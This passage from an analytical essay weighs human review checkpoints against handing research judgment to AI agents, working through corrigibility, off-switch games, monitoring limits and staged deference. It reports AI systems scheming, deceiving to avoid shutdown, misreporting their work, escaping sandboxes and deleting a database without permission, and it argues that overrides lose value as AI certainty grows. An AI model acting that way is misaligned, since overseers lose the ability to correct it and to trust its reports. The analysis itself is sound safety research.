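Suppose the agents in the recipe project propose an action worth +10 to the laboratory if it is good and −30 if it is bad. They can act at once or wait for a reviewer, who judges wrongly one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. If she stops the action, the result is worth 0. If *g* is the chance that the action is good, the average results are

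acting at once = 10g − 30(1 − g) = 40g − 30

waiting for her = 0.8 × 10g − 0.2 × 30(1 − g) = 14g − 6

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 92.3% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 7.9 |

At 90%, the reviewer stops 18 good actions and 8 bad ones out of every 100, so more than two-thirds of her stops are mistakes. But the good actions would have gained the laboratory 180 and the bad ones would have lost it 240, so it is better off with her.

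This calculation works like the one that weighs a missed error more heavily than a blocked result, so it also has a turning point. Above 92.3%, checkpoints lose more than they save. The turning point rises to 99.2% if the loss from a bad action is 300 instead of 30, or if a wrong stop merely delays a good action, losing 1 instead of all 10. With both changes, it is 99.9%. So checkpoints are most valuable where a mistaken stop is easy to undo and a mistaken approval isn't.

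### Whose estimate to use

Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about *g*. Suppose the agents estimate a 99% chance that the action is good, while the research lead estimates 80%. The laboratory loses about 1.7 per action by waiting if the agents' estimate is right, and 3.2 by acting at once if hers is right.

The laboratory may not know whether to believe her or the agents. With these numbers, it should keep the checkpoint if it thinks her figure has more than about a 35% chance of being right. A vague feeling that the AI might be wrong isn't enough. But if a bad action would cause a loss of 300, the laboratory should wait even if it fully accepts the agents' 99%.

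It is also somewhat circular to use the agents' figure to decide whether to check the agents. If they are overconfident, the figure is too high. If their aims are wrong, it may accurately estimate the wrong thing, such as the chance that the action raises a score. The reviewer's estimate doesn't have this problem, though it may be worse in every other way. The laboratory needs evidence from outside the AI, and the tests that could provide it are central to proposals for handing over judgment in stages.

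### AI systems that accept correction

A checkpoint is useful only if the AI lets people use it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also keep itself correctable as it changes, and ensure that any systems it builds are corrigible too.

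They argue that most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist being stopped or corrected. An agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it if it stays switched on with its goal unchanged. This holds even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the proposed change by its current goal.

One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button, but Soares and colleagues prove that the size of the reward is a problem. Suppose the agent gets 100 points for finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 5 points to mislead them, which lowers the chance to 10%.

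If shutting down earns 20, honesty yields 60 on average and deception yields 87.5, so the agent deceives them. If shutting down earns 150, the agent does better when it is shut down, so it would give up 5 to raise the chance of that to 90%, perhaps by doing something alarming. It gains nothing from influencing the decision only if shutting down and continuing are worth the same to it, at 100 each.

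Such an agent is indifferent to the button, which is not enough to make it corrigible. For example, it would have no reason to put any effort into repairing a broken button. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

They also advised against building an agent that wants to resist and then blocking the ways it could do so, because a very intelligent agent might find another way. AI companies haven't been able to wait for a better solution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning that a model's aims match what people intend, so during training it relies heavily on isolated computing environments and monitoring. Checkpoints are least reliable when they are most needed, because an AI whose aims have gone badly wrong has the strongest reason to get around them.

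The proofs are about idealised agents that maximise a fixed quantity. Language models learn their behaviour through training and may not work like that, so the proofs are better evidence of what could go wrong than of what today's research agents will do.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an AI a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot's goal is to satisfy one person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

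If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. In the example above, at an 80% chance that the action is good, acting yields 2, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 8. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its next best option, or 6 in this case. At 99%, waiting yields 9.9 and acting yields 9.6, so the incentive shrinks to 0.3, and it falls to zero when the robot is certain.

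People make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault.

If the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

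Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and |μ| is how much the robot expects to lose if she does so for no good reason. E[π′] measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, E[π′] is zero, and letting her decide can only do harm.

The formula supports the case against human judgment steps. If the AI becomes more certain while the person's judgment stays the same, σ² shrinks and the incentive eventually turns negative. Even a perfectly cooperative AI, with no aims of its own, would then expect to do better by taking away her switch. The approach also works without bell curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on five statistics.

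A designer could make the AI less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it keeps deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model, the AI can learn what the person wants only from her decision. An AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. A laboratory's agents have other sources, including years of messages and past decisions.

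Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. An AI could be unsure what satisfies people but certain about how to find out. In their example, it is told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off, because it doesn't doubt the instruction, which is where its programmers made their mistake.

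### When disobedience pays and when it doesn't

In the off-switch game, the robot starts out uncertain about what the person wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what happens as a robot learns this from a person's orders. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. At each step, the robot sees her order, updates its estimate of what she wants and then chooses what to do.

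They prove that if she ever errs in this way, a robot that makes the best use of her past orders does better on average than one that always obeys. To gain this advantage, the robot must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse her judgment is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about her wishes.

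The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what she could want. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues left some features she cared about out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still learned to do as well as possible in the end.

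In the recipe project, the agents might learn from hundreds of decisions that the research lead cares about accuracy and cost. Suppose she then rejects a cheaper recipe because it produces a model whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. If the agents' understanding of what she wants doesn't include that concern, her decision will look to them like a mistake that they have good reason to ignore. An AI can't easily tell whether it has spotted a human error or misunderstood what people want.

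Milli and colleagues suggest a partial test. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether its own method would have led it to obey if that order had been the first it received. If it would often have disobeyed, the robot probably lacks some of the features and should keep obeying. This test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. But it can detect only gaps that affect the orders in the trial period, and the research lead may not reject anything for being hard to follow until months later.

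They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Because this conclusion is about what people want, it gives the research lead less support when she overrides the agents on a question of fact, such as whether the 10% saving is real.

### Why a system's own record may not reveal a changed goal

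Li and colleagues prove that having other AIs check a record of everything an AI does isn't always enough to tell whether it is pursuing the right goal. If two situations would leave the same record, but the AI is pursuing the right goal in one and the wrong goal in the other, no checker that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all read only that record.

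In their example, a coding agent is supposed to update one service, which it reaches through an alias, a name that stands for the real address. If someone has pointed the alias at a different service that gives the same responses, the agent updates the wrong service and its log still looks correct. In the recipe project, the agents might load a file named "clean test set" that no longer holds the clean test set, and people could then draw wrong conclusions from an accurate log.

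The proof applies only where two such situations are really possible, which someone has to establish for each system. More information can sometimes remove the ambiguity. In the coding example, an authenticated record of which service the alias points to would do so.

That information needn't come from a person, even if the authority to set the goal does. Li and colleagues mention reliable labels and authorised specifications as other possible sources, and a sensor or an automatic search can supply some of what is missing. They also cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a few human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer. So their proof supports having a source of information that the agents don't control, but it doesn't show that a research lead who reads the agents' report adds anything, since her information also comes from the record.

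### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues also give a rule for spacing checks. Suppose each step of a long task has a chance of at least *p* of being right if all the earlier steps were right. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all right is then at least p^L. If the laboratory wants this to stay at or above a target τ, the longest stretch the rule allows between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

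| Chance that a step is right | Steps between checks, target 50% | Steps between checks, target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

With a 50% target, a task of 10,000 steps would need 770 checks at 95% reliability, 148 at 99% and 15 at 99.9%. Checks become much rarer as the AI improves, but they don't disappear while its steps can go wrong and its tasks keep getting longer. If the tasks stay the same length, the rule eventually requires no check before the end. At 99.99% reliability and the same target, the AI could take 6,931 steps between checks.

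A step here is a complete unit of work, such as writing, testing and fixing a piece of code. The laboratory has to measure *p* for the specific work it plans to do, because a figure from familiar tasks may be too high for a new kind of experiment. The rule is cautious, because an agent may notice and fix its earlier mistakes.

The rule determines when to check but doesn't ensure that the check works. Li and colleagues calculate that with 95% reliability, checks every 13 steps and a checker that corrects 99% of faulty work, the chance that at least one check in a 100-step task leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If the reviewer corrects only 40%, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 94%.

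These figures also depend on the assumption that checks never spoil correct work, which is false if the argument from error is right. A reviewer who reverses 5% of correct work does more damage the more often she checks, so the spacing rule alone can't justify frequent human review.

It also doesn't prove that several checks are better than one at the end. For the same 100-step task, Li and colleagues put the chance that an error survives a single final check at no more than 1%, assuming the checker is still 99% likely to correct the work. They warn that the two limits describe different events and so can't be used to rank the two schedules. But the comparison shows that the case for earlier checks depends on some errors being harder to find or repair later.

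### Steps that nobody can undo

Some errors can't be repaired. A laboratory can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, though it can stop a training run and resume it later from a saved copy. Li and colleagues therefore want a check before every serious irreversible action, even if the last check was recent. They mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database without permission when nobody was supposed to change the code, and a check after the next 13 steps would have come too late to prevent this.

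They add that some consequences arrive too quickly for any person to respond and so require automatic safeguards. For example, a laboratory could deny agents permission to delete original data, instead of relying on a reviewer to refuse each request in time.

Companies already use irreversibility to set priorities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a dangerous capability only if, among other things, its harm could be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical", so checkpoints come earlier when the possible harm is greater.

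In the recipe project, this reply supports requiring a person to give the final sign-off and to approve any run that might produce a dangerous model before it starts. It gives little reason to have a person approve the small trials, because the laboratory can discard a bad result afterwards.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in 2026. After a security incident involving its agents in July, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. It delayed its largest planned run for longer because it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run restarted on August 28 under new requirements.

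In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that training resumed 11 days later, on October 1, after tests, repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems.

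Late that month, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do.

These decisions are good evidence that the company's stopping points were real. People could halt expensive work, and they did so even though, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, the September pause hurt the company competitively.

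They are much weaker evidence that people judge research well. The training pauses followed security incidents, and none of these accounts describes a person who read an AI's research conclusion and saw that it was wrong. An automatic rule could have stopped training as soon as a model reached the internet. OpenAI did stress in August that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, and not just a reaction to the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

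Human judgment had a larger part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing. Tests can measure how often a model misreports its work, but someone had to decide how much misreporting to tolerate. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that there is always a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But the decision concerned whether a product behaved acceptably, not which research ideas were correct.

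Deciding when to restart also took judgment, and AI did much of the work that informed that decision. During the September pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their isolated environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. This is some evidence that the pause was useful, but nobody can know what would have happened if training had continued.

Being able to stop also depends on noticing that something is wrong. In July, OpenAI paused its training only after the incident. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

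A company can also remove a stopping point that it set for itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That makes the delay a better example of people stopping before anything forced them to, but the decision concerned the pace of development and did not test anyone's research taste.

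OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before it is released to the public. Its leaders warned in November that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. They want the first industry-wide limit on capability to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models reliably. If developers can't, a person at a checkpoint can still stop the work but won't have a good way to tell when to do so. In the off-switch game, stopping at random is never better than letting the AI follow its own best guess.

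## The view that judgment should be handed over in stages

A laboratory can hand decisions to AI one kind at a time, as tests show that the AI makes that kind better than people do, and keep people on choices about values. In the recipe project, the agents already start small runs without asking. If their forecasts of full-size results are more accurate than the research lead's for a year, the laboratory might let them accept or reject findings, and later let them approve large trials within a budget. The research lead would still decide what the laboratory is trying to achieve.

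People who hold this view accept much of the case against human judgment steps. They expect AI to eventually judge research better than people, and they see no point in keeping human reviewers once they make the results worse. But they want evidence that an AI is ready before each transfer of judgment, because it may seem ready when it isn't.

### Partial and full deference

Deference means leaving a decision to an AI without being able to check it in substance. Ryan Greenblatt explains in detail how to do this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Under full deference, people trust AIs with virtually all of the work, including building successor AIs, handling outside dangers and choosing strategy. People couldn't stop the AIs if the AIs' aims turned out to be badly wrong. Under partial deference, a laboratory relies on AIs for some hard-to-check work while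 people do the rest. Greenblatt expects laboratories to defer on particular tasks well before they defer on everything.

A laboratory can also come to defer to AI without deciding to. Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day while a researcher still presses the approve button. Even at one minute per task, she would need about 167 hours to review one day's work.

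### What Greenblatt expects of the AIs

Greenblatt expects human labour to become uncompetitive because AIs will be fast and numerous as well as capable. AIs no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. He imagines a project in which thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies work for months at 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy does 12.5 years of work in three months. On confusing conceptual questions, people may also need years to check work that would have taken them years to produce. A developer that waited for them would fall behind its rivals.

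Besides being good at coding and running experiments, AIs in this role must anticipate safety problems, choose strategies in areas where they seldom learn whether they were right, and make progress on questions that have no agreed method. They must also try hard even when nobody could tell if they didn't. Greenblatt wants them to sustain roughly the level of top human experts in safety research over enormous amounts of work. He doubts that commercial pressure alone will produce all of these abilities, because companies find it easier to improve what they can quickly measure.

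But top experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Greenblatt replies that AIs that reason as well as any of several thoughtful but opposed experts would probably be good enough, because experiments would settle many disputes and the AIs could pursue several approaches at once. He thinks poorer reasoning within this range might make the work several times slower without greatly raising the risk. His argument is less convincing when the experts disagree about whether to build the next model at all, because a laboratory can't both build it and hold off.

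### Why he prefers weaker AIs

Greenblatt would hand judgment over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. His main concern is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme. Less capable AIs are also easier to oversee during training, less able to seize power and less dangerous if someone steals them.

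He mostly dismisses the objection that smarter AIs would finish sooner. Suppose people need four months to prepare the handover, and the AIs then have to do work that would take people two years. AIs that are 20 times as fast as people need about five weeks, and AIs that are 500 times as fast need a day and a half. The faster AIs shorten the whole process only from about 22 weeks to about 17, because human preparation takes most of the time. The first trusted AIs could also study whether to trust stronger ones, and they would have far more working time for this than people do.

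The plan depends on the minimum capability the AIs need being fairly low. Some of the work offers very little data, so the AIs may need to learn from few examples as efficiently as top experts do. An AI that could do that and also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime might quickly become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he has no particular solution if it does.

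### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they can improve their successors. Greenblatt says AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make later AIs more so while avoiding catastrophe. The term refers to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but not after a large one.

A made-up example shows why the starting point matters. Each generation of AI inherits the previous generation's flaws, repairs some of them and introduces 10 new ones. An AI with fewer than 50 flaws repairs half of those it inherits, while one with 50 or more has such poor judgment that it repairs only 5%.

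| Starting flaws | After one generation | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 60 | 67 | 73.7 | 80 | 200 |

The two AIs start out fairly similar, and a test that couldn't distinguish 40 flaws from 60 would be useless for deciding whether to hand over judgment.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the first handover is good, he tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. This estimate is a guess about systems nobody has built, and it assumes the hardest part has gone well.

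### What stays with people

Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would deal with the immediate dangers, keep options open and stay corrigible to a group of people or an institution that people run. People could also make up for the AIs' weaknesses. For example, if AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could choose the strategy until later AIs were good enough at it.

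But values are hard to separate from the rest of the work. Greenblatt considers an AI that lobbies a government to act against a dangerous rival system. Someone has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, especially if the rival is using superhuman persuasion. If the AI works at 50 times human speed, an hour of human deliberation takes up the equivalent of 50 hours of its working time. It would therefore have a strong reason to settle most such questions by predicting what people would say.

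People could keep only the highest-level strategic decisions and take advice from the AIs. Greenblatt doubts that this would much reduce how trustworthy the AIs have to be. That doubt is understandable, since people would depend on the AIs' advice.

Handing over in stages is safer if people can take decisions back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might return decision-making to people after a handover. Greenblatt would have the AIs keep reassessing whether deference is going well and bring people back if that would be better. But a laboratory that relies on this needs the AIs to recognise when they shouldn't be trusted.

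### The danger of a rushed handover

Greenblatt concentrates on a rushed handover because he thinks developers may have to carry one out. He warns that it poses "huge risks" and says buying more time for safety work would be highly preferable. If developers had only a few months, possibly while AI was still improving rapidly, he expects that testing would probably be "a huge mess", though a few years would make it much easier. Testing depends on human taste and labour, and AIs can't greatly speed it up until they are nearly ready for deference anyway.

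He also mostly assumes that someone has already solved scheming and the other problems that would make tests badly misleading. He thinks scheming is probably most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. So even if all his proposals worked, much of the risk would remain.

If developers can't get more time, Greenblatt thinks full deference to AIs just above the minimum is probably the best option left. He says that with little enough time, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. A laboratory in that position would hand over judgment because of a deadline, without the protection of waiting for evidence. He also warns that company leaders might ignore the AIs' advice to slow down, or train them not to say that the company has been reckless.

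### Clymer's three strategies

Clymer describes three ways a developer could hand over to AI. The developer could give an AI the whole remaining job of building safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The developer could instead give the AI only the job of building a somewhat more capable successor that is also safe, and that successor would then do the same. Or the developer could ask the AI whether to trust it, and follow the answer.

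Repeated handover is close to Greenblatt's basin. Each AI faces only a small step, so people need only test the first AI on less ambitious work than a single handover would require. But small errors could build up from one generation to the next. Clymer hopes the AIs would catch and repair them, but doesn't claim to know that they would.

Asking the AI is the strategy that takes the least effort and is the easiest to fool. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI is trustworthy. A trustworthy AI would say yes 90% of the time, and a scheming one would always say yes. After hearing yes, the developer should lower its estimate slightly, to 78%. A no would be much more informative, because in this example only a trustworthy AI ever gives it. Clymer raises a different problem. Even if the AI is honest, the developer may not know what it ought to consider before answering. He would therefore combine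 the strategies, so that people understand what the later work involves.

Clymer and Greenblatt both compare AIs with the people they would replace rather than with a perfect standard. They differ more on how hard testing will be. Clymer expects it to be relatively straightforward to show that AIs match human abilities, and thinks trust is the harder condition to meet. Greenblatt thinks that even if the AIs aren't scheming, it will be difficult to show that they do good work on questions people can't check.

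### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith proposes an earlier milestone than full deference to AIs. He wants AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. At that stage, people could still evaluate the research and step in when they found a problem.

He argues that building these AIs can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the research itself. So if people could reach superintelligence safely on their own, they could also build these AIs first and use their help. The AIs might succeed where people alone would fail, and they would probably be faster. The argument is sound, but it doesn't address the possibility that a laboratory could build such an AI without being able to tell that it had succeeded.

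Carlsmith lists many ways that automating alignment research could fail. The AIs might scheme, or people might be unable to evaluate their work. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good research for an AI to learn from. A company might also spend too little time, money or computing power on the work. He favours trying anyway because he finds the alternatives no more comforting. They include hoping that the problem is easy, keeping up a long global pause, and using AI to develop computer emulations of human brains that could do the research instead.

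Carlsmith's account also suggests an order for the stages. Research on outcome-gradable problems is the easiest to evaluate. People can evaluate empirical science by its predictions and by further experiments, and they have done this fairly well. For conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers a safety plan has overlooked, they mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. For example, AIs could run large numbers of experiments on whether having two AIs debate a question helps people judge the answer.

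### Who certifies the AI

Before each handover, someone must decide that the AI's judgment is good enough. People can count how often the AI was right on questions whose answers eventually become known. For questions whose answers nobody can check, the decision to trust the AI is itself a human judgment, and a research lead who judges such questions badly may also be bad at recognising an AI that judges them well.

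People can sometimes recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, as when a student follows a proof. Clymer's proposal in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) relies on a similar ability. People would grade agents on how they respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties, instead of on whether they reach the expected answer. The questions would be ones the graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. If the agents learn to improve their own beliefs, they could reach conclusions that their graders couldn't have.

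One reader replied that the real worry is subtly flawed work that people can hardly tell from good work. Graders who miss the errors would reward agents for making them. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle problems would find them, but he limited this claim to the kinds of problems people can identify.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that the danger remains even if no AI is scheming. In their view, human judgment is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks, so the research will contain errors that nobody detects. The research aims to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI. People or AIs must infer it from many separate results,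 and they could draw an overconfident conclusion even if each result is correct. For instance, they might treat five studies as independent evidence when all five rest on the same doubtful assumption.

### Track records on settled questions

The most obvious way to certify an AI is to record its judgments and wait to see whether they prove correct. For example, a laboratory could ask the agents and the research lead to predict, separately and in advance, which small-scale gains will hold at full scale.

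Only the cases where the AI and the researcher disagree help to show which is better. Suppose they agree on 160 of 200 predictions, and of the other 40, the AI is right on 26 and the researcher on 14. If they were equally good, one of them would still get a lead at least that large about 8% of the time. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. An AI that makes no serious mistake in 60 decisions could still have a true error rate of almost 5%, and the laboratory would need about 3,000 decisions without a serious mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.1%.

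The record will also leave out rejected projects unless the laboratory runs a random sample of them, which it can afford to do for small experiments but not for the largest runs. A new model would need a new record, since what the laboratory learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

The biggest weakness of this view is that the settled questions may differ from the ones that matter most. An AI could predict training results very well and still misjudge whether its successor is safe. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AIs of nearly human ability might seem fine at first and make people complacent. A good record on easier questions could create the same complacency.

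### Agreement between independently built systems

A laboratory could instead ask several AIs and trust the answers they all agree on. Suppose three AIs are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they all agree 73% of the time, and when they do, they are wrong about once in 700 cases.

Now suppose that half of each AI's mistakes come from blind spots that all three share. When all three agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time. Adding more AIs of the same kind doesn't help. With ten, unanimous answers are wrong about 8% of the time, because the AIs all still fail on questions in their shared blind spots but agree less often on the rest.

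Different companies' AIs are likely to share some blind spots, since they learn from much of the same writing and from people with similar training. Clymer's "parliament" of AI advisers, trained under slightly different conditions, might reduce the influence of individual graders, but it wouldn't remove a mistake all the graders make. Greenblatt would similarly combine different ways of reasoning, and someone would have to choose how much weight to give each.

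The laboratory needs questions with known answers to find out how many mistakes the AIs share, so this method also depends on track records. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because if two AIs give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, and the laboratory knows which question to investigate. But on a question of values, both answers may be defensible.

### Results on held-out problems

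The third method is to hide known answers from an AI and see whether it can find them. Clymer suggests withholding everything after 2020 from its training, then checking whether it makes superhuman forecasts and rediscovers later research, including alignment research up to 2025. This is faster than waiting for new results, and the AI can't succeed by repeating an answer it has seen.

Keeping the answers out is difficult, because later ideas appear in all kinds of documents. Another reader of Clymer's proposal objected that an AI could distinguish original research from questions people know how to grade unless its knowledge was strictly limited, and that such limits might leave it unable to do much of the work. Greenblatt suggests using research that organisations never published, including some by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This avoids part of the problem, but there is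 little such research.

On conceptual questions, the hidden answer is often what human experts concluded, so an AI that reached a better conclusion would score lower than one that had learned to imitate experts. Greenblatt accepts that similarity to human answers is a flawed measure and that optimising for it too hard could make an AI worse. Forecasts avoid this problem because actual events determine the correct answers, but they test only some of the abilities the job requires.

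Greenblatt's more ambitious idea is to measure how far good behaviour extends beyond what people checked in training. A laboratory could train some AIs with weak oversight on short tasks, then use its best oversight to evaluate them on longer, harder ones. If their work stayed good as the gap between training and testing widened, the laboratory would have some reason to trust its best AI a little beyond the limit of what people can check. The laboratory would still be extrapolating, and Greenblatt doesn't expect clean measurements. He also proposes trial projects a fifth as long as the real one. If the AIs were going to work for five months at 50 times human speed, the trial would last a month and each copy would do about four years of work, which people would then have to evaluate.

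### Which decisions could go first

These methods work best for accepting or rejecting findings, because a larger run often shows whether a gain was real. A laboratory could hand over that step fairly early. It could then hand over the approval of medium-sized trials, which are small enough for it to run some rejected proposals as a check. The choice of research questions would come later, because the results take longer to arrive and their value depends partly on what the laboratory wants.

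The safety part of the final sign-off is the hardest to hand over to an AI based on evidence. The record of past models can't settle whether a much more capable one is safe, several AIs could make the same mistake, and there is no known answer to check theirs against. But the research lead has no proven record here either, so the laboratory's inability to certify the AI's judgment isn't evidence that hers is better. If the laboratory can't tell which of them to believe, her veto is still worth keeping, as other checkpoints are, because a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken release.

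## Whether people still add accuracy when the AI is better

A laboratory that hands judgment over to AI in stages needs to know when its human reviewers stop improving the results. Reviewers could still add accuracy alongside a better AI if the two err on different cases. This is called complementarity, and it means each could correct some of the other's mistakes. To benefit, the laboratory must also work out which to believe when they disagree.

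### Three reviewers against an AI

Suppose an AI correctly answers 90% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finding is real, and each human reviewer correctly answers 70%. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, all mistakes are independent, and nobody says how sure they are.

The AI's answer is then worth odds of 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. A reviewer's answer is worth 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. Independent odds multiply, so if the laboratory asks *k* reviewers and they all disagree with the AI,

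odds that the AI is right = 9 / 2.33^k

| Reviewers, all disagreeing with the AI | Odds that the AI is right | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |

With one reviewer, the best rule is to ignore her, because the AI is still more likely to be right when they disagree. Adding a second reviewer doesn't change that. But when three reviewers all disagree with the AI, their answer should be used instead. This happens about 59 times in 1,000 questions, and the reviewers are right about 34 times and wrong about 24. Following them in these cases raises accuracy from 90% to 91%.

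More reviewers would help more. With nine, the laboratory should overrule the AI whenever at least six disagree with it, which raises accuracy to 95%. But if the AI is right 99% of the time, it takes six unanimous reviewers to outweigh it, and asking six raises accuracy only to about 99.05%, which is hardly enough to justify their time.

### Shared mistakes and confidence

Three reviewers can outweigh the AI only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose all three are wrong on 2% of the questions because they share a blind spot, perhaps a kind of bug that none of them learned to look for. Each is still right 70% of the time, but their unanimous answer is worth only 8.3 to 1 instead of 12.7 to 1. That is less than the AI's 9 to 1, so the laboratory should ignore them again.

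Shared mistakes do similar damage when the questions that are hard for the AI are also hard for the reviewers. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time overall but only half the time on the questions the AI gets wrong, letting three reviewers overrule the AI when they all agree lowers accuracy to 89.3%.

Even one reviewer can be useful if the laboratory knows how sure she is of each answer. Suppose she is right on 70% of questions overall, but is sure of her answer on a fifth of them and right on 95% of those. A laboratory that uses her answer when she is sure and the AI's answer otherwise gets 91% right, the same as with three reviewers who don't say how sure they are.

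The AI's confidence can help in the same way. If the AI can identify a tenth of all questions where it is right only 60% of the time, using an ordinary reviewer's answers on those also brings overall accuracy to 91%. So a laboratory can't judge whether a reviewer can help from her average accuracy alone.

### Teams against the better of the two

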